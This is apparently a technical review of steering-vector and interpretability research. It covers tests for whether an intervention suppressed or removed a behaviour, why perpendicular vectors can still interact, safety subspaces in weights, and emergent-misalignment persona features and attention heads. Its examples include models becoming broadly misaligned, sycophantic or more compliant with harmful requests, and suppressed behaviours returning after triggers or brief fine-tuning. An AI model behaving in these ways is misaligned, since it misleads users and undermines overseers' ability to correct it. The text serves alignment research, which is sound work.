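An intervention has suppressed a behaviour if the model no longer shows it in ordinary use but, under certain prompts or after brief training, still shows it more readily than a model that never learned it. If no such difference remains, the intervention has removed the behaviour. Standard questions cannot distinguish these outcomes because the model scores low in both cases. The tests below can, if researchers compare the model with one that never learned the behaviour.

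| Test | Comparison | Sign of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the training prompt or format | Same prompt on the model before it learned the behaviour | Higher rate in the treated model |
| Try related, opposite and harmless prompts | Same prompts on that earlier model | Some prompts work only on the treated model |
| Train briefly on the behaviour | Same training on a model that never had it | Faster return in the treated model |
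| Train on unrelated data | Treated model before this training | Return without any new examples |

Inoculated models often fail the first two tests. Models repaired with consistency training mostly passed them, but could still fail the third, as QwQ-32B did after PACT. Unlearning with gradient difference failed the fourth when LoRA editing followed it.

Failing to bring a behaviour back in tests is weaker evidence than succeeding, because nobody can try every prompt and the triggers are hard to guess. How much this matters depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can control the system prompt and block further training, so reliable suppression may be enough. If the weights are public, users can supply both the trigger and the extra training that could bring the behaviour back.

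## Whether perpendicular directions are independent

Using perpendicular steering vectors may be a simple way to avoid interference. A team can calculate the angle between two vectors in seconds, whereas a full test needs several versions of the model and often thousands of questions. After examining three pairs, Kang and colleagues suggested that nearly perpendicular vectors combine well. MAT-Steer penalises overlap between its vectors.

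Interventions along two perpendicular directions are independent only if three conditions hold. Adding a vector along one direction must leave the activation's component along the other unchanged, later layers must keep the two components separate, and each behaviour must depend only on its own component. Algebra guarantees the first condition, but the other two depend on the network.

### A counterexample with two coordinates

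Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, which both start at 0, and a unit in a later layer computes

$$\max(0,\; x + y - 1).$$

Intervention A adds $(1, 0)$ and intervention B adds $(0, 1)$. The unit outputs 0 with either one alone and 1 with both, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, although the two vectors are perpendicular. At half strength, both interventions together still give 0, so a test with weak steering would miss the interaction. Real MLP layers contain thousands of units that respond strongly only when their input passes a threshold.

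Perpendicular vectors can also have side effects on the same property. If refusal depended on $x + y$, A and B would each raise it by 1 and together by 2. The effects add, so the vectors don't interact, but each changes a property it may not have been meant to affect. Vectors that overlap need not interact either. If a score is a linear function of the activation, $I$ is zero whatever the angle between the vectors, even if they point the same way.

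For a smooth score $f$ and small pushes $\alpha a$ and $\beta b$, the interaction is approximately

$$I \approx \alpha\beta\, a^\top H b,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the activation. The formula for merged weight changes has the same form. Knowing that $a^\top b = 0$ does not make $a^\top H b$ zero unless $f$ curves equally in every direction.

### What a small cosine shows

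The residual stream of an 8-billion-parameter model commonly has 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, in absolute value. Unrelated vectors should therefore have a near-zero cosine, so finding one is weak evidence of anything special about the two vectors. A cosine of 0.1, though small, is more than six times the typical value for random directions.

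Directions for alignment properties are often much further from perpendicular. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared directions for seven traits. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility had positive cosines with one another on average, and so did those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The average cosine between the two groups was negative in every model. A team that adds an honesty vector and subtracts a sycophancy vector may therefore push the activation twice in a similar direction.

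The angle between two directions depends on the coordinates. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but doubling the second coordinate turns them into $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, which have a cosine of −0.6. If the next weight matrix halves that coordinate, the output is unchanged even though the angle has changed. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Park, Choe and Veitch which concludes that ordinary angles cannot show whether two concepts are causally independent.

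Park, Choe and Veitch propose measuring angles with a causal inner product instead. They replace $a^\top b$ with $a^\top M b$ and choose the matrix $M$ so that concepts that can vary separately, such as the language of a word and its grammatical gender, are perpendicular. For vectors added to the model's last activation, $M$ can be the covariance matrix of the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. Two steering vectors are then perpendicular if the changes they cause in the token scores are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. This is closer to what a team wants to know because it concerns effects on the output. But it describes only the final step from activation to token scores, so it would not detect a threshold unit in an earlier layer.

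### How later layers connect perpendicular directions

Wollschläger and colleagues directly tested whether perpendicular directions are independent. They used gradient descent to find a second direction that controlled refusal, constrained to be perpendicular to the standard refusal direction. Then, using 128 harmful prompts, they removed one direction from the activations at every layer and measured how strongly the other still appeared.

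When the researchers removed either of the two perpendicular directions, the activations in later layers pointed less along the other one than they normally did. Removing a direction cannot reduce the component along a perpendicular direction at the same layer, so the effect must come from the attention and MLP modules between that layer and the later ones.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $\ell$ under study,

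$$\cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\big),$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the normal activation and $x^{(\ell)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation when $\mu$ has been removed at that layer and all earlier ones. When they added a penalty for breaking this condition to the search, they found several directions that controlled refusal and barely affected one another. Independent directions do exist, then, but a researcher has to look for them, and perpendicularity alone does not identify them.

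The exact equalities almost never hold, because removing $\mu$ shortens the activation, which raises its cosine with every direction perpendicular to $\mu$. The effect is small, about 2% if the activation has a cosine of 0.2 with $\mu$. More importantly, the condition concerns removing directions, while most steering adds them. It also covers only $\lambda$ and $\mu$, so A and B can meet it and still interact if the threshold unit in the counterexample writes its output along a third direction.

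The same study gives another reason not to rely on a single angle. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the researchers found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, and every combination of a set's directions with non-negative weights controlled refusal. A steering vector can therefore be perpendicular to the standard refusal direction and still lie along another direction that controls refusal. This supports one of Li and colleagues' explanations for why removing the standard direction from steering vectors helped so little.

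### A case where nearly perpendicular vectors combine well

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the claim. The researchers steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards taking risks, and measured the models' behaviour in two gambling tasks and their self-reports in two questionnaires. The table shows the median effects, measured in standard deviations of the effects that random vectors produce. The researchers counted effects above 3.5.

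| Source of the steering vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

(For task instructions, the lower figure is for a personality questionnaire and the higher one for a questionnaire about risk.)

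Vectors that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-report, and each kind had little effect on the other's target. When the researchers mixed one vector of each kind, both behaviour and self-report moved in the intended directions in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the models' reports and actions moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as cautious while taking more risks.

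These figures count only the direction of each change, so a mixture whose effects were much weaker would still count as a success. Removing the remaining overlap between the two vectors before mixing them hardly changed the results, so the angle between them did not explain the failures. A better predictor was how much the behaviour vector changed self-report when used alone. For each additional unit of this side effect, the share of mixtures that moved behaviour and self-report in opposite directions was 3.8 percentage points lower. A team would have learned more by testing each vector on both properties than by calculating the cosine between them.

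Kocielnik and colleagues also found separate vectors that depended on shared processing. One group of vectors came from task instructions and the other from the model's own choices, and both changed the model's behaviour. When they removed from each vector whatever it shared with the other group, the vectors kept about 92% of their effect. When they instead removed the other group's directions from the activations at every layer, the vectors from task instructions kept only 61% of their effect, and those from the model's own choices kept 40%.

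This fits the results on refusal, but the larger loss does not prove that the vectors share a concept of risk. Removing directions throughout the network can also disrupt the model's ability to give a numerical answer. In a related test on self-report, the researchers removed directions for superficial features such as quantities and response format. This stopped steering from working, while removing an equal number of random directions did not impair it. But removing the feature directions also changed the answers of the unsteered models, so it damaged more than steering.

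### Forcing personality vectors apart

If traits overlap, a team can alter the vectors until they are perpendicular. The Big Five personality traits are a good test because their vectors overlap heavily. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, report these cosines:

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
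| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.04 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.46 | |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.68 | −0.48 |

Making all five vectors perpendicular weakened steering substantially, though the researchers give no figure. They therefore removed the overlap only between pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

How much each vector changes depends on the method used to make the vectors perpendicular. The greedy method keeps one vector and removes its component from the next. It leaves the openness vector intact but turns the extraversion vector to a cosine of only 0.73 with its original. The symmetric method finds the perpendicular set closest to the originals. Applied to this pair alone, it would give each new vector a cosine of 0.93 with its original.

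Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested several such methods on Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They steered for each trait in turn, and a judge model scored all five traits from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in scores between positive and negative steering in the Llama model with the symmetric method.

| Trait steered | Original vectors: target | Original vectors: largest change in another trait | Perpendicular vectors: target | Perpendicular vectors: largest change in another trait |
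|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 | 2.9 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 | 3.2 | −3.1 |

On average, the perpendicular vectors moved their targets as much as the original ones did. But the largest side effects were still about as big as the intended effects, and their average size fell by only 7%. In the Ministral model it fell by about 15%.

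This is good evidence that perpendicular vectors can have large side effects, but it is a weaker test of removing overlap, because the new vectors are perpendicular to one another and not to the original trait directions. For openness and extraversion, the new openness vector would still have a cosine of 0.37 with the original extraversion vector, about half the initial overlap. If the original vectors were the directions the model uses, the side effects should have fallen by roughly half. They fell much less, so overlap between the vectors explains only part of them. Some of the rest may come from the traits themselves, because a text that sounds anxious may also seem less agreeable to a judge.

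The greedy method appears to have failed badly in the Llama model, where steering towards conscientiousness lowered the score for that trait by 3.0 points. A sign error is the more likely cause, although Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim blame the order in which the method handles the vectors. One measure of how much of its original signal each vector kept fell as low as −1.00, which suggests an exact reversal. Removing overlap cannot reverse a vector, but standard numerical routines for this calculation sometimes flip signs.

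They also report that making vectors perpendicular reduced fluency. With openness vectors, for example, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 under positive steering and from 3.8 to 2.8 under negative steering. However, the baselines of 5.0 and 3.8 come from the earlier study, and fluency fell about as much with methods that removed only part of the overlap as with the strictest method. Some other difference between the two studies may therefore be responsible.

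*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* also found that the greedy method eliminated the overlap between trait vectors but barely changed behaviour. The Big Five vectors in that study were nearly perpendicular from the start, unlike those in the table of cosines, presumably because the two teams built their vectors from different texts.

Overlapping vectors can also have small side effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors for nervousness and carelessness correlated at 0.601, but steering with the nervousness vector raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by only 15.4.

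### Whether a joint direction is the sum of two single ones

Adding two vectors assumes that the direction for having both traits is some mixture of the directions for each. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* by building the joint direction separately. They used eight styles of thinking from Jung's theory of personality. The theory has little scientific support, but the geometric test does not depend on the theory being right.

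The researchers had a language model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters. The models under test then played these characters and answered a questionnaire, which gave each character a score for every style. For a single style, the steering vector was the average activation for the ten highest-scoring characters minus the average for the ten lowest. For a pair of styles, the researchers ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and did the same. They then looked for the weights that brought a mixture of the single directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ closest to the joint direction $u_{12}$, and measured what was left:

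$$r = u_{12} - w_1 u_1 - w_2 u_2.$$

Since $u_{12}$ has length 1, a residual of length 0 means the mixture matches $u_{12}$ exactly, and a residual of length 1 means it captures none of $u_{12}$. The table gives average residuals for 12 pairs.

| Model | Matching single directions | Unrelated single directions | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
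| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

A residual of 0.38 means that the mixture of single directions accounts for 86% of the joint direction's squared length. The fit varied a lot between pairs. Across the three models, the residual ranged from 0.05 to 0.24 for one pair and from 0.60 to 0.68 for another. Gemma's low average residual is weaker evidence than it looks, because unrelated directions also fitted well there, and for half of the pairs one of the two single directions contributed very little.

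The residual is perpendicular to both single directions, as the remainder of a best fit always is. Checking only the angle between $u_1$ and $u_2$ would not reveal it. The residual may just be noise, however. Each group has only ten characters, so the vectors also reflect whatever else those characters happen to have in common, and this would leave a residual even if joint directions were exact sums. Some characters also probably belonged to both the single and joint groups, which would make the fit look better than it is. Building each joint direction twice from different characters would show how much of the residual is noise.

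Zai and colleagues did not steer with the fitted mixtures, so it is unclear whether the missing part affects behaviour. In Llama, a joint vector for one pair changed both of the pair's scores. Steering with the mixture for the same pair at the same strength would be an easy next test.

### Looking for a safety subspace in the weights

Researchers similarly hope that weight changes for safety occupy their own subspace, a set of directions that other training can avoid. SafeMERGE, for example, uses the difference in weights between an instruct model and its base model as a guide to these directions. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

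For each weight matrix, they took the change caused by alignment training and found its $k$ strongest directions, the columns of a matrix $U_k$. These define a projection $P_k = U_k U_k^\top$, which splits any later weight change $\Delta$ into a part inside the candidate safety subspace and a part outside it:

$$\Delta = P_k\Delta + (I - P_k)\Delta.$$

They repeated the analysis with weight changes from training only on safe answers.

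Training on harmful answers and training on mathematics placed about the same share of their weight changes inside the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, the share should be larger for harmful answers. Keeping only the part of each weight change inside the subspace preserved more of the gain in mathematics, and more of the harmfulness, than keeping an equally large part along random directions. The strongest alignment directions therefore seem to be ones in which any training has a large effect.

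The researchers next fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then tried to filter out the harm. In Qwen2.5 3B, this training raised mathematics accuracy from 0.61 to 0.73 and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. With half of the directions filtered out, accuracy was 0.65 and harmfulness was 1.69. Filtering out random directions instead gave an accuracy of 0.64 and a harmfulness of 1.57, so the alignment directions had no clear advantage.

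To look for a safety subspace elsewhere, they compared the main directions of different weight changes. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of dimensions $k_V$ and $k_W$, their overlap is

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Two random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space score $\max(k_V, k_W)/d$ on average, and this baseline matters. Two planes that meet at a right angle in ordinary space share one line and score 0.5, which is below the random average of 0.67.

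All the weight changes overlapped more than random ones would. The changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics, not alignment. In models trained only on safe answers, the safety changes also overlapped more with mathematics than with harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same general pattern when they used DPO for the safety training, and safety was not separate from other learning in any layer.

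The result is a serious problem for defences that filter weight changes in this way, but it does not show that safety and other abilities are inseparable. Multiplying $\Delta$ by $P_k$ from the left restricts which directions a layer can write to, whatever its input. Suppose a weight change is

$$\Delta = u p^\top + u q^\top,$$

where $p$ is a direction typical of harmful prompts, $q$ is a perpendicular direction typical of mathematics, and $u$ is the direction that the layer writes to in both cases. Filtering out $u$ removes both effects. Filtering on the input side, with $\Delta(I - pp^\top)$, removes only the effect on harmful prompts. The projected gradients used in successive unlearning work on the input side, which is why they can protect some inputs exactly in a linear layer.

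### Weight changes and activation directions

This study seems to conflict with Li and Kasneci's finding that removing one learned direction from a steering vector eliminates most of its harm to refusal and largely preserves its intended effect. But a steering vector shifts activations by one fixed vector, whereas a weight change shifts them by a vector that depends on the activation, usually in many layers. An edit that separates safety from usefulness in one steering vector therefore need not do so for all the shifts a weight change produces.

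The two studies also chose their directions differently. Ponkshe and colleagues took the strongest directions of a weight change without checking what each one did, while Li and Kasneci chose a direction by its effect on behaviour. This difference may matter as much as the difference between weights and activations, since removing the standard refusal direction from steering vectors also worked poorly.

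Ponkshe and colleagues also recorded activations for mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts, and compared the main directions of each set with the same overlap score. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematics. However, this test compares the directions in which activations vary most, which may have little to do with what controls refusal. If two sets of prompts each had 50 main directions and shared 49 of them, the score would be at least 0.98, but the remaining direction could determine whether the model refuses.

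Li and Kasneci's results suggest that the part of a steering vector that weakens refusal can be this narrow. They compared removing one, two, four and eight learned directions from a power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B. The original vector raised average compliance with harmful requests by 8.9 points. Removing one direction brought compliance 6.8 points below the unsteered level and left the vector's effect on power-seeking intact, at 1.11 points compared with 1.10. Removing two lowered compliance a little further but cut the effect on power-seeking to 0.49, and removing four or eight did no better than removing one. The comparison covers only one vector in one model, and the effect on power-seeking was weaker with two directions removed than with four or eight, which suggests that the search for directions is somewhat unstable.

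## From interference to how properties are represented

When a vector for truthfulness weakens refusal, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the two properties together. A team would then have little hope of separating them with a better vector. The argument has two premises:

1. Interventions on properties A and B interfere.
2. If the model represented A and B separately, these interventions would not interfere.

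It follows that A and B share a representation, meaning that the model uses some component, such as a direction or an attention head, for both. A parallel argument starts from a side effect instead of interference in the strict sense. Both arguments are valid, and there are many examples of interference and side effects, but the premise that separate representations would prevent them is weak.

### How separate representations can interfere

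A steering vector can contain two properties because the examples behind it did. Suppose the model represents sycophantic agreement along $u_A$ and praise along $u_B$. Subtracting average activations then gives

$$v = u_A + \big[P(\text{praise} \mid \text{agreement}) - P(\text{praise} \mid \text{no agreement})\big]\,u_B.$$

If 70% of the agreeing examples contain praise and 20% of the others do, $v = u_A + 0.5\,u_B$. Steering with $v$ increases praise even if the model represents agreement and praise entirely separately. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines its sycophancy persona by both praise and agreement, so a vector built from that definition probably mixes them.

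The same problem makes angles between vectors hard to interpret. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "calm" and "dependable" correlate at 0.751, and those for "calm" and "careless" at −0.714. *PERSONA* attributes these correlations to stereotypes the model learned from its training text. That is plausible, but they could also come from stereotypes in the examples used to build the vectors.

How much two vectors overlap also depends on how they are built. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions as 406 fictional characters with known Big Five scores. Directions fitted to predict each trait overlapped little. The directions of greatest variance tended to align across traits but apparently carried little information about them, so their overlap is weak evidence of how the model represents personality.

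Interference can also arise when steering pushes activations outside their normal range. Frising and Balcells got coherent text up to a strength of 0.4 and gibberish beyond it. The change can be subtler. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters away from their default assistant role. Mild steering made the models more willing to adopt other characters, while strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. A side effect is therefore better evidence of a shared representation if it persists within the normal range, since one that appears only at high strength may reveal little about ordinary processing.

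Separate representations can also compete at the output. Suppose a reply can open by refusing, agreeing or correcting the user, and the model turns a score $s_i$ for each opening into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

When the scores are equal, the model refuses 33% of the time. Adding 2 to the refusal score raises this to 79%, and adding 2 to the agreement score instead lowers it to 11%. If the effects were additive, making both changes would give 56%, but the formula gives 47%. The interaction is −9 points, although each intervention changed only its own score.

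Real models also have narrow points before the output. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions four models of 7 to 20 billion parameters effectively use at the token just before the answer. The measure is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$th main direction. It equals $n$ if the activations vary equally along $n$ directions and not at all along others. The values ranged from 8.6 to 14.7. At tokens in the body of the prompt, they were above 33 in the three models with reported figures. Two random directions in a 15-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.26 in absolute value, so unrelated decisions can easily overlap there.

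Finally, two benchmarks may measure the same behaviour. One sycophancy test includes a question about what lies beneath Denver Airport, along with the user's belief that it is a secret military base. Agreeing is both sycophantic and untruthful, so a single change in behaviour can change both sycophancy and truthfulness scores. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) notes that a single sycophancy score shows how much a model agrees but not why. Researchers may also mistake one property for two. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats explicit praise and implicit validation as measures of one tendency to flatter. If that is right, an intervention that reduces both has worked as intended rather than interfered with a second property.

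The second premise would be easier to defend if it covered only pure interventions that stay within the normal range and are scored with independent tests before any shared output step. Few published experiments meet all these conditions.

### Why clean composition does not show separation

We also can't safely infer that interventions act on separate representations from the fact that they combine cleanly. Their effects on a shared feature can add up. A side effect can also vanish because two shared features push a score in opposite directions, or because the test prompts don't activate the shared feature, as with misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a cue.

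Whether two properties are represented separately can also depend on the layer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions for sycophantic agreement (endorsing a user's false claim) and genuine agreement (endorsing a true one). Their cosine similarity was about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25, and they partly realigned from layer 30. Steering at layer 25 could therefore appear to change one kind of agreement without the other, even though the model hardly distinguishes them at layer 5.

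### Three accounts of sharing

The simplest explanation is that superposition makes features overlap by accident, so steering one would move others slightly. Side effects would then be weak, and their direction would vary between independently trained models. At the overlap typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a push of length 10 along one feature moves the activation only 0.16 along another, so large side effects would need far more overlap. The shift in political answers, left in Gemma and right in Llama, fits the predicted variation in direction but seems too large for a single chance overlap.

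On a second account, the properties depend on a shared trait or persona. Training text contains many kinds of characters, and some traits tend to appear together. A vector that makes the model act more like a reckless character could therefore change its honesty, its medical advice and its attitude to the law. The side effects should be substantial and have the same sign in models trained on similar text.

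A third possibility is that the model represents two properties separately but uses the same circuit to act on them. A circuit is a set of components that work together, such as attention heads in neighbouring layers. The heads in Llama 3 that contribute to both wrong answers and refusals may form such a circuit. If they do, replacing their outputs should affect both behaviours, while probes at earlier layers could still tell the properties apart.

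These accounts can all be partly true. Superposition need not be random, since training might place related features at similar angles every time. Superposition would then be hard to distinguish from a shared trait.

### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the most dramatic evidence that properties share representations, because training on one narrow fault produces many others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, then searched for the responsible features inside the model in four steps.

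1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the original model's middle layer.
2. Find the 1,000 features whose activation rose most on the test prompts after harmful fine-tuning.
3. Steer with each one, and keep those that cause misalignment in the original model and suppress it in the fine-tuned ones.
4. Interpret the ten strongest from the texts that activate them.

The strongest feature, which the researchers called the toxic persona, was active on speech by morally questionable characters. In their tests, the increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, a level at which the standard test detected no misalignment.

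Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pretraining text. Making a bad character more active is an efficient way to raise the probability of bad car advice, but it also makes that character's other habits more likely. This is strong evidence that one feature can influence several kinds of misbehaviour in one model.

However, the toxic persona feature does not control every kind of misbehaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with another feature, linked to sarcasm, did increase factual errors. Different training sets also activated different mixtures of features and produced different kinds of misbehaviour. These results fit a family of related personas better than a single evil one.

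The broad misalignment was also partly separable from the insecure coding that caused it. When a model that had learned to write insecure code was then trained on correct health advice, its misalignment score fell to 0.5% in 35 steps. But it remained more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) helps explain why the general fault appears. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn a narrow version of the misbehaviour, with its own linear representation, if training includes an extra KL penalty. The general version reaches a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations, so ordinary training favours this shared representation even though the model can learn a separate one.

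### Whether misaligned models share a direction

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets develop similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* describes a similar convergence in the weight changes. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the convergence depends on which datasets researchers compare. The table shows the average cosine similarity between directions in two 32-billion-parameter models.

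| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

In Qwen, medical advice was more similar to unpopular tastes in the same chat format than to the same medical advice written as code. Much of the reported convergence may therefore reflect format, which is again the problem of confounded examples. Format could also hide convergence, since two vectors could share a misalignment component and still have a low cosine similarity because their large format components point in different directions.

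In Olmo trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised the rate to 15.28%. This is good evidence that no single direction works for every dataset. It is less clear why removing the second direction, which is nearly perpendicular to the first, more than tripled the rate. Repeating the test with random directions would show whether the increase is specific to that direction.

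Li, Dai and colleagues also argue against the persona account. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, models misbehaved more on prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to the average for the training prompts. The rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no consistent pattern, with correlations from −0.66 to 0.69. These results are evidence against a persona that is equally active on every prompt, but they are consistent with one that becomes active mainly on prompts resembling the training data. Conditional misalignment also appears mainly on such prompts.

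A draft by Hunter on the forum LessWrong compares six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors form three groups: medical advice, financial and sports advice, and profanity or malice. The average medical vector was 100° from the average profanity and malice vector. Yet profanity and malice vectors were 57–64% effective at steering the advice models, while advice vectors were only 12–15% effective at steering the profanity and malice models. So here too, nearly perpendicular vectors can have overlapping effects. The draft is inconsistent about whether the groups share a component, so it only weakly supports any account. It also found medical and financial vectors nearly unrelated, although they had a cosine of 0.77 in Olmo, so the convergence may vary between models as well as between formats.

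### Personas in independently trained models

Most of these comparisons are between fine-tuned copies of one model. The copies start with the same features and circuits, so agreement between them may be an accident of that model's pretraining. Comparing models from different developers is harder because their activation spaces have unrelated coordinates.

Lu and colleagues solved this by comparing roles. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, computed an average activation for each, and found the main directions along which the roles differed. They checked whether the same roles lay at the same ends of these directions in each model. For the first direction, the correlation between any two models was above 0.92. This direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles resembling the usual assistant, such as reviewers and consultants. Agreement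 was weaker for later directions, and the third was nearly unrelated between Gemma and the other two models.

Steering towards the assistant end reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. Steering away made the models more likely to adopt other identities. Capping, which limits an activation's component along this axis to its usual range, reduced harmful answers without degrading general abilities, so abnormal activations are unlikely to explain the effect.

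The similarity of the axes in three separately trained models is the best evidence for the persona account, because accidental overlap should not produce it. It supports one broad axis rather than a shared representation for any particular pair of properties, such as honesty and refusal. Some of the similarity may come from writing style, since bards and consultants write very differently.

The axis probably originates in pretraining. The main directions in Gemma's base model were nearly identical to those in the chat model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy change mostly early in pretraining, though refinement continues throughout.

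A persona may also change what other directions represent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes experiments on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for phishing emails, but in an evil persona it is strongly active for phishing emails. A direction that tracks whether a claim is true also depends on the persona. A sycophancy vector that altered the persona could therefore weaken an honesty vector even if the two were perpendicular.

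### The same attention heads in three models

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested the circuit account on Qwen2.5-3B. They fine-tuned three copies on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far transplanting each head's output into the original model moved that model along the copy's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for every copy, whereas random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average.

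They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

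The answers remained as coherent as before. The researchers also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned copy to another. On average, these outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

These results are good evidence that the heads contribute to misalignment in all three copies, but weaker evidence that the copies arrived at the same heads independently. The researchers built every copy's misalignment direction from the same pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, so some similarity in the rankings is expected. The final tests used only nine prompts, and more than half of the medical model's misalignment survived the replacement. All three training sets also contain bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that honesty and refusal, for example, share these heads.

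### When moral value affects grammar and price

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied sharing without any harmful training. They asked models to rate sentences for morality and grammar, and objects for their price. They wrote 17 descriptions of acts ranging from very good to very bad, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Another set mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. Moral value was therefore independent of both grammar and price, and human ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05. The table shows correlations for four of the models.

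| Model | Grammar rating with morality | Price rating with morality | Price rating with real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings followed the morality of the scene more closely than the object's price. It also gave a low grammar rating to a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop.

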